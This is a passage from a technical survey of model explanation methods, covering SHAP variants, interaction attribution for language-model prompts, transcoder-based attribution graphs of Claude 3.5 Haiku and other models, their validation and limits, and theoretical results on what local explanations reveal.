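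When there are too many perturbations to run, KernelSHAP uses a random sample of them, so its estimates can vary from run to run. TreeSHAP avoids sampling for models made of decision trees. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write a tree as a sum over its leaves, the end points where it stores its predictions. A short formula gives each leaf's contribution to a feature's Shapley value, and adding these contributions over all leaves and trees gives the exact value.

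The comparison of Ana with Ben fits in a tree with three leaves: 80 for applicants with a job and savings, 20 for those with only a job, and 20 for those without a job. The model reaches the first leaf only after both features have switched to Ana's values. The job switches second in half of the orders, so this leaf contributes half of 80, or 40, to the job's value. Switching the job leads to the second leaf only if the savings haven't switched yet, which also happens in half of the orders, so this leaf contributes half of 20, or 10. Switching the job always moves the model away from the third leaf, which contributes −20. The total is 40 + 10 − 20 = 30, as before. The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves instead of the number of subsets. The result is exact for that model and baseline, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

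### Interventional and conditional values

When features are correlated, the way of filling in the missing ones also matters. If T is the set of known features, the two main choices are:

interventional: v(T) = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

conditional: v(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T]

Here E is an average over the population. The interventional version draws the missing features from the whole population, regardless of the known features. The conditional version, also called observational, draws them only from people who share the known features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but computed interventional ones, as an approximation that assumes independent features.

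Suppose the bank also records whether an applicant has a payroll account. Exactly the applicants with a job have one, and the loan formula does not use it. Against the average applicant, Ana's values are:

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 22.5 | 10 |
| Payroll account | 0 | 10 |
| Savings | 22.5 | 25 |
| No past default | 5 | 5 |

Ana's payroll account implies that she has a job, so the conditional version divides the credit between these two features. It also gives her savings more credit, only because the bank stores the same fact twice. The interventional version avoids both effects, but it has to run the formula on hypothetical applicants with a payroll account and no job, a combination that no real applicant has.

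Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional values on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the things they describe. To measure the effect of a cause, one sets its value without changing anything else. Merely observing the value also changes what one expects of every correlated feature, so the effects of those features mix with its own. They therefore warned against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional values, and they note that SHAP's developers have since changed the software for trees accordingly.

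*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recounts that Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management. They objected that interventional values depend on the model's behaviour at points where there are no data, which can give highly correlated features implausibly large contributions. The loan formula behaves sensibly for combinations of features that no real applicant has, but a neural network trained only on real applicants might not. LIME has the same weakness on tabular data. A compromise is to compute interventional values using only realistic combinations of features.

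Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the health records of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional values still gave it some credit, because it correlates with features the model does use, such as waist circumference. This would mislead someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses. It could help someone who suspects that a model has reconstructed race from other features, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation analysis can also find such substitutes.

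They then ran one test for each purpose. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and hypothetical applicants replaced their features with the average values, starting with the feature that had the highest Shapley value. The predicted risk fell much faster when the applicants followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional contribution is exactly the change produced by replacing that feature with its average.

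The second test used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a sparse linear model and tried to recover the 40. Conditional values identified more of them than interventional values did, because they also credit genes that the model dropped in favour of a correlated one. This supports using conditional values to learn about the world through a model. The case for interventional values is stronger when the aim is to explain what a bank's own model did in refusing a loan.

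### Interactions

One number per feature cannot express that a job and savings count only together. Shapley interaction values add a number for each pair or larger group of features. For two features i and j and a set T that contains neither, the calculation starts from:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is what the two features add together, minus what each adds alone. The Shapley interaction value is a weighted average of this difference over all sets T. A positive value means the features are worth more together than separately, and a negative one usually means they are partly redundant. For Ana's job and savings, with Ben as the baseline, the value is 80 − 20 − 20 + 20 = 60.

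A related measure, the Möbius coefficient, assigns each group of features only what its smaller subgroups leave unexplained. It gives Ana's job 0, her savings 0 and the pair 60, which shows that a job adds nothing without savings. These explanations can become very long, because a hundred features form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five.

### Interactions in long prompts

Language models depend heavily on combinations of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to "never" and to "fails", but don't show that this sentiment comes from the two words together. Earlier methods for computing interactions could handle only about 20 inputs. SPEX can handle about 1,000 if only a few of the possible interactions are large.

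SPEX masks parts of the text and writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each group of words. Masking a word reverses the sign of every term whose group contains it. SPEX chooses the masks in a pattern that merges the terms into a few hundred sums. Because few terms are large, many of these sums contain only one large term. SPEX then shifts the pattern in known ways and records which shifts change the sign of each sum. When a sum has one large term, the sequence of signs identifies the words in that term's group, much as an error-correcting code lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy line.

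Kang and colleagues tested how well the resulting surrogate predicted the outputs of two small language models on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each text, using three data sets of reviews and questions. For long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods that score features one at a time. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the same experiments, SHAP predicted these outputs less well than guessing their average. Random masks remove about half of the text, whereas SHAP's surrogate has to fit the full and the empty text exactly. This is a good reason not to use SHAP values to predict the effect of large deletions.

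Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They gave the model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. It answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed this mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues thought this might mean the model was over-fitted to the original puzzle, which is plausible, but the interaction alone does not prove it.

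For 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model, which takes a lot of compute if the model is large. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs for equally accurate explanations. Butler and colleagues found in 20 examples from two tasks that when a group of words has a large interaction, the smaller groups inside it usually do too, and ProxySPEX relies on this pattern. Boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, learn such patterns from little data, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's output on masked inputs and then extracts the interactions from the trees.

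Butler and colleagues tested this on reviews and passages of 256 to 512 words, articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 parts. For a text of 256 words, their budgets ranged from about 4,100 to 16,400 runs. About 200 terms were enough to describe what the trees had learned. But these terms describe the trees, so where the trees fit poorly, the interactions may not be those of the language model. Trees also do poorly when a large interaction occurs without smaller interactions among the same inputs.

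Two papers from 2026 support the assumption that few interactions matter. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, the largest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced a language model's output on every masked version of an input. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* reports the same pattern across several models and data sets. Checking every masked version is possible only when the input has few parts, so these results are weaker evidence for prompts with hundreds of words.

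ProxySHAP, introduced by Thies and colleagues in 2026, also trains boosted trees on the outputs for masked inputs. It then applies the leaf-by-leaf formula behind TreeSHAP, which is much faster on deep trees than ProxySPEX's method. Where it helps, ProxySHAP also adds estimates of the interactions in the part of the output that the trees failed to predict. This correction works best with fewer than 30 features and can make the estimates worse for larger groups. Across 54 data sets of tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, and it ran on inputs with more than 1,000 features. Many of the models for tables were boosted trees, which may favour ProxySHAP, but it kept its advantage on other types.

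In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of runs by estimating something simpler, how the output would change if one token (a word or part of a word) were removed and the rest kept. Measuring this directly takes one run per token. Their algorithm estimates the effects of all the tokens at once, to within an error ε, and the number of runs depends on ε but not on the length of the prompt. It needs access to the model's internals, and the guarantee holds only if the combined effects of many tokens are small enough, which they call stability. In experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the effects shrank as stability requires.

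The effects of changing one input at a time do not divide an output among its inputs. Ana's score would fall by 60 points if she lost only her job, and by 60 points if she lost only her savings. These effects add up to 120 points, twice the difference between her score and Ben's.

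## Replacing parts of a language model to trace one output

LIME, anchors and SHAP need only a model's outputs, but following the model's computation requires access to its internals. Ameisen and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic, replace part of a language model with components that are easier for people to read. They then trace how this altered copy reaches one output on one prompt. They applied the method to a small research model with 18 layers and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

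### Layers, attention and MLP blocks

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to them. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

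Each layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. It has several heads, and each head gives the earlier tokens weights that determine how much information it takes from each one. These weights form the head's attention pattern. The MLP block works on one token position at a time, using many simple units called neurons. The model also normalises the lists between steps by dividing each one by a measure of its size.

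Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread across many neurons.

### The cross-layer transcoder

A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate an MLP block. It has many more units than the block has neurons, but only a few are active at any time. An active unit often corresponds to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. Researchers call these units features. They belong to the replacement model, whereas the features in LIME and SHAP are parts of the input.

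In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the list of numbers at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP block in that layer and in every later one. For layer l, with input xₗ, the two steps are:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ · xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗ · aₖ, summed over all layers k up to l

Here aₗ lists how active each feature is, and ŷₗ is the transcoder's imitation of the MLP block's true output yₗ. E and D are tables of numbers that training adjusts. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

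reconstruction loss = Σ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖²

sparsity loss = λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the imitation and the original, summed over the layers. The sparsity loss sums over every feature i, and ‖Dᵢ‖ is the size of that feature's effect on the outputs. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the sparsity loss roughly counts the active features. The constant c sets how quickly tanh levels off. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the imitation easier to read but less accurate.

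The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. To label a feature, researchers read the texts on which it is most active and look at the output tokens it promotes. They sometimes mislabel features. For example, Ameisen and colleagues first thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5.

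LIME works on any model straight away, but a transcoder has to be trained for each new model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for an open model with 2 billion parameters would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that trained a transcoder for a model with 1 billion parameters in 17 hours on eight such chips.

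Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder's imitation gives a general replacement model, which can run on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on varied prompts where the 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to keep trivial cases from inflating the result. The replacement's most likely token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts, so the replacement is too inaccurate to explain the original's answers. Small errors add up from layer to layer because later features receive inputs distorted by earlier replacements, and were not trained on such inputs.

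### A copy that is exact on one prompt

The team therefore builds a new, corrected copy for every prompt, which they call the local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the numbers it divides by in normalisation, and the output of every MLP block.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their recorded values, so that the copy does not compute them again.
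4. At every layer and token position, add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP block's recorded output and the transcoder's imitation.

The copy now matches the original exactly on that prompt, in its output and in the numbers inside it. The match does not carry over to other prompts. Suppose that on the first prompt one number in an MLP block's output is 5.0 and the features produce 4.2, so the error term is +0.8. On a second prompt, the true number is 3.0 and the features produce 3.5. With the old error term, the copy would give 4.3, which is further from 3.0 than the uncorrected 3.5.

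Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which behaves in the same way. For example, the line 9 + 6·(x − 3) approximates the curve x² well near x = 3. Both equal 9 at x = 3, and at 3.1 the line gives 9.6 instead of 9.61, but at 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. However, prompts have no simple equivalent of the distance from 3, and changing one word can change the attention patterns completely.

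Step 4 would make any replacement exact, even one with useless features, because the error terms would supply whatever is missing. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the features are good. A better indication of quality is how much of the computation passes through features rather than error terms.

### Attribution graphs

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the copy much simpler. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so the value that a feature receives before the threshold is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts. An attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight:

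A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the activation of the source and w is the strength of the connection through the frozen model. If a feature's activation is 2 and the strength of its connection to a later feature is 1.5, the edge has a weight of 3. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold, much as SHAP values add up to the difference between an output and its baseline.

The main example in *Circuit Tracing* is an invented acronym. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right place, such as "say D" as the first letter. It then goes through features for "say DA" and "say DAG" to the output. Other features represent being in the middle of an acronym.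 The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out.

Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of edges, so a program prunes it. The program ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If "Digital" supplies half the input of a "say D" feature, and that feature supplies 40% of the input to the output, the path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. To add up paths of every length, the program computes:

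B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A is the table of rescaled edges and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The entries of B measure how much each node influences each other node, directly or indirectly. The program then keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the total influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

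Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output along paths that never touch an error term. The completeness score is more lenient and gives partial credit. It is the share of the input to each node that comes from something other than error terms, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. Nodes that the program has pruned count as errors. For another acronym, the trade-off was:

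| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then group related nodes by hand, so the final diagram depends partly on their judgement. For example, three features in the "DAG" graph respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers combine them into one "supernode". Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic grouping methods, but none worked for all their cases.

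It is still unclear how much better transcoders are than the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on all their measures, and that the cross-layer version did best. On one prompt, its graph had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for a set of single-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) limited the number of active features in a different way, which raised the score by a further 0.04 on 100 prompts. But in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which used 30 prompts, only one of two kinds of single-layer transcoder scored higher than a similar number of neurons. Neurons also have an advantage over all transcoders, because a graph with every neuron needs no error terms.

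### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the corrected copy, and the original model may work differently. To check whether it does, researchers change a group of features in the original model by adding the corresponding numbers to its MLP outputs, then compare the effects with the graph. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics" weakened the "say DA" features, which matched the graph.

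When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 + 59, the graph showed separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The two paths therefore seem to be real, but the explanation does not predict exactly what happens when one of them fails.

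These experiments are a weak test of the graph. With attention frozen, a direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph, because the experiment and the graph use the same connection. Only indirect effects, in which A changes B and B then changes C, seriously test the graph. The researchers also picked the layers at which suppression had the largest effect. If the graph were complete, setting features to zero should have been enough to change the output, but they often had to push features to negative values. Effects on the model's final answer are the most convincing evidence, because they depend least on these choices.

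In one of two broader tests, the team removed each feature in the graph in turn, for 20 prompts, and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features in the same order. The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which connections matter most. But the team did not test whether the sizes of the effects matched, and some of the agreement probably comes from direct connections, where disagreement was very unlikely.

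The second test compared the whole corrected copy with the original. The team made the same change in both and measured how the numbers inside them shifted. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two shifts was about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, where 0 would be a perfect match. The two shifts differed considerably more in later layers, especially in size. Ameisen and colleagues think that the frozen normalisation may be the cause, because normalisation keeps the numbers in the original model from growing too large. Larger transcoders imitated the MLP blocks more accurately, but the copies built with them matched the original's shifts no better and sometimes slightly worse.

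The cross-layer design may add to the problem. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each feeding the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But the single-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, which the merged graph could not show. If the original model works that way, the merged graph misdescribes it.

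### Answers that depend on attention

Because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model, it cannot explain them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows only that the output came from the earlier word "Sally", not why the model attended to that word. Earlier research on simpler models had already explained this. Certain attention heads attend to a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

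The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When asked what year the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the question. This is true but useless, since a wrong answer could be explained the same way. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their graphs are "essentially useless" for this reason.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. Before the model converts them into weights, a head's attention scores depend on two lists of numbers, one from the token that is looking for information (the query) and one from the token that may supply it (the key). If both lists are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

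score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · aⱼ · (vᵢ · W · vⱼ) + remaining terms

The first feature in each pair comes from the query and the second from the key. Their activations are aᵢ and aⱼ, the lists of numbers that represent them are vᵢ and vⱼ, and W belongs to the head. The remaining terms cover constants and whatever the features miss. In the Aunt Sally example, one important pair matched a feature for names of aunts and uncles with itself. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the key side in a selected group of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. Moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer to match.

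This makes up for the most serious omission in the original method, but it has drawbacks. With a hundred active features on each side, a single score involves 10,000 pairs of features. The pairs also explain only the score for each token, while the attention pattern depends on how all the scores compare. To work out which heads carry an edge, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with features that divide up the numbers passed between layers instead of imitating the MLP blocks. The step through an MLP block is then no longer linear, and they warn that the resulting explanations may be highly local to the prompt.

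Other researchers have looked for simpler ways to describe attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from a few readable features in two open models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying single heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains the model to use fewer attention connections. To account for 90% of an edge, a retrained version of GPT-2, an older open model, needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads. But such an explanation applies to the retrained model, so it does not explain an answer the original has already given. Much of the available software still freezes attention, which Draye and colleagues list as a limitation of their library.

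### Error terms and missing features

Error terms have no readable meaning, and nothing in the graph leads into them, so a path traced back to one ends there. On some prompts, error terms dominate the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capital letters, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text of this kind. This seriously limits the study of attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which often use unusual text.

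A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features promote a "can't answer" response, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know that the "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found these features by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. But they had to suspect such a mechanism before they could make the comparison, and the graphs are meant to reveal mechanisms that nobody has thought of.

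Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, used it for case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They informally estimate that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they believe that even the successful cases revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They describe the published cases as existence proofs and as a biased sample, because they could only choose from prompts on which the method worked. A good graph can therefore show that a mechanism exists on one prompt, but the published cases cannot show how common it is.

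### From one prompt to others

An attribution graph would generalise most directly if the same features appeared on similar prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A "say during" supernode on one prompt may therefore contain different features from a supernode with the same label on another. Smaller transcoders have more general features, but they capture less of the computation.

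Another approach is to ignore prompts altogether and read the connections between features directly. For two features, the part of the connection that does not pass through attention is the same on every prompt. Ameisen's team calls these fixed connections global weights:

V(s→t) = (sum of the source's output weights in the layers before t) · (the target's input weights)

With millions of features, many pairs that are never active together have a large weight between them by accident, and these connections have no effect. When the team listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no obvious link to games. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together gave a more sensible list. But this correction can make a tiny weight look important, and it handles suppression badly, because when one feature reliably switches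 off another, the two are never active together.

Global weights worked well for addition. The researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed into features for numbers that end in 5. The structure they had found for 36 + 59 was part of a general one. But this success depended on listing every possible input, which is also possible for the loan formula with its eight kinds of applicant. For ordinary language, Ameisen's team found most global connections hard to understand, and they describe their graphs as only "locally valid".

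Features found on one prompt can still have the expected effect on another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph for this prompt includes a group of Texas features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed this group and activated California features found on a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, repeated this kind of swap on a much larger scale with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. They first grouped the features automatically. For every graph, their program runs four or five related prompts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and records where each feature is active. A feature that responds to "Texas" every time goes into a Texas group. A feature that is active just before the word "capital",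 whatever the preceding word, goes into a "say capital" group. They then tried to redirect the model's answer from one item to another:

| Question | Swaps tried | Success with grouped features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
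| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Birardi and Paulo left attention free to change, which makes this a stricter test than the earlier ones. For each swap, they tried several combinations of groups and several strengths and counted the best result. This raises the success rate, but a similar search with random features still mostly failed. The groups therefore capture something that carries over between prompts with the same wording. Birardi and Paulo developed the method on state capitals, and the results for products and paintings show that success on capitals does not guarantee success on other questions with the same two-step structure.

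### Looking for what recurs

An experienced person takes about two hours to read one graph by hand, according to a figure Birardi and Paulo cite, so comparing hundreds requires automation. *ADAG* (2026) groups components automatically and uses a language model to summarise each group. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automatically labelled graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia texts and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were. People reviewed the ten rated highest and found two worth presenting. In one, features for rivers were active on a sentence that is about a highway and never mentions water. The next word was "Fork", and further sampling produced the name of a river, so the features may reflect what the model was about to write.

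Other researchers look for the parts that stay the same across prompts. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) makes small changes to a prompt and separates the graph's stable core from the nodes that vary. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured overlap across inputs for two alternatives to transcoder features, whole model components (coarser) and single neurons (finer). For each input of a task, it selected the most influential 10% and checked how many belonged to a set shared across the task's inputs. For whole components, the median was 88.6% or 78.4%, depending on how influence was measured. For neurons, the overlap fell below 2% under a stricter definition of the shared set. Large components do many unrelated jobs, so they can recur on every input without explaining much. As the paper notes, reuse alone does not show that a set of components matters for the task.

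Pooling features from many graphs and testing them on new prompts is more convincing. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied software that lets a language model store facts from earlier conversations. The model extracts facts, decides whether to add, update or delete a stored fact, and answers questions from the store. For each of the three operations, they traced 200 graphs and kept the features that recurred most often. They then switched off the ten most important of these features on prompts they had set aside. In a 4-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-3, this changed the probability of the model's own answer by 0.37 to 0.70 more than switching off ten random features from the same layers.

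These features matter beyond the prompts on which the researchers found them. However, all prompts for a given operation followed the same template, and the researchers traced only cases in which the model succeeded. The result therefore supports generalising to other successful cases of the same narrow task, but it does not provide a general account of how the model uses memory.

### Do signs of error transfer between tasks?

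One can also measure a graph's overall shape instead of reading it. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) asked whether graphs of wrong reasoning steps differ from graphs of correct ones. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and school-level word problems. For each step of a written solution, they recorded graph properties such as how many features were active, how strongly they were active and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these properties whether the step was wrong.

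The table gives the classifier's AUROC, the percent chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Training data | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| Logic only | | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic only | 61.6 | | 57.0 |
| Word problems only | 45.8 | 55.1 | |
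| All three tasks | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

Within a task, the graphs revealed more about errors than the other methods did. Most of this advantage disappears when a classifier trained on one task is tested on another. Of the six such transfers, only the one from arithmetic to logic beat the best method without graphs, and two did worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on arithmetic and word problems, but it had seen examples of both, so this does not show that it would recognise errors in a fourth task. Even within a task, a classifier set to catch 95% of the errors would also flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in word problems.

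The graphs were more useful for diagnosing a single mistake. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied the result by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. Zhao and colleagues set that feature to zero and ran the step again. The model then added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. Zhao and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, not a general way to repair errors.

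### Other models

Researchers have used the procedure on many models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to an open model that accepts images as well as text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the graph to explain a measure of whether a concept is present inside the model, rather than to explain the next token. Whether findings about one model hold for another is a separate question, best illustrated by planning.

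Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and changing them changed both the line's last word and the words leading up to it. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for the same behaviour in five versions of Qwen-3, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They say a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit. In their simplest test, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" and must write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Only the largest version reliably chose "an" when it was correct, and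 the two smallest always chose "a".

The graphs showed features for the later word even in models that did poorly. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the activation of these features by five, the models chose "an" much more often, but multiplying random features did not help. The features had almost no effect when "a" was correct. This suggests that they matter mainly when a model has to override its usual choice, so an explanation for a sentence that needs "an" does not apply to one that needs "a" in the same test.

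The poetry result did not generalise to Qwen-3. The larger Qwen-3 models found a correct rhyme more than half the time, and features for the rhyming sound were often active in advance, but the models rarely chose earlier words to lead up to a particular rhyme. Qwen-3 may lack the mechanism, or its transcoders may fail to capture it. We cannot tell which from this comparison, because both the models and the transcoders differ from those in the Claude study. Either way, the "rabbit" graph is evidence only about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

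A transcoder can also become outdated when the model it was trained on changes. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and kept using the transcoder trained on the unedited model. The replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about related facts. Training the transcoder further on the edited model did not restore the score.

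## Mathematical results on what a local explanation says about other inputs

Ana's LIME surrogate gave the wrong score for Ben, and a language model's corrected copy diverges from the original on a second prompt. These examples show that a local explanation can fail on other inputs, but not whether a better method could avoid the failure. Several groups of researchers have proved theorems about that question, and in most of them the answer depends on what the reader already knows about the model.

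### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues start from the conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all inputs only if the model is already simple. To prove a version of it, they first define a minimum standard of usefulness. The explanation must let a reader rule out some behaviour of the model that the output alone left possible.

Let F be the set of functions that the model might be, given what the reader knows in advance, such as "a decision tree with at most three levels". The reader then learns the output at the input x₀, and after that the explanation. Each step can shrink the set:

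F₁ = all functions g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F₂ = all functions in F₁ that have the same explanation at x₀ as f

The explanation is informative about n other inputs drawn at random if, with probability above zero, some function in F₁ produces a list of outputs on those inputs that no function in F₂ can produce. Otherwise, it is uninformative.

In the loan model, suppose a reader knows only that the bank scores eight equally common kinds of applicant and that Ana scores 80. The other seven scores could be anything. Ana's SHAP values against the average applicant add up to 50, so the average score must be 30, and the other seven scores must average about 22.9. The explanation is therefore informative, because it rules out a model that gives everyone 80, but it does not determine any one of the other seven scores.

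An explanation that repeats the output is perfectly faithful but uninformative. An explanation can also rule out some functions and still be uninformative. For example, the gradient of a three-level decision tree is almost always zero, and a zero gradient at x₀ excludes only trees that split exactly there. Moving such a split very slightly leaves the outputs on any random sample unchanged, so the reader learns nothing about other inputs.

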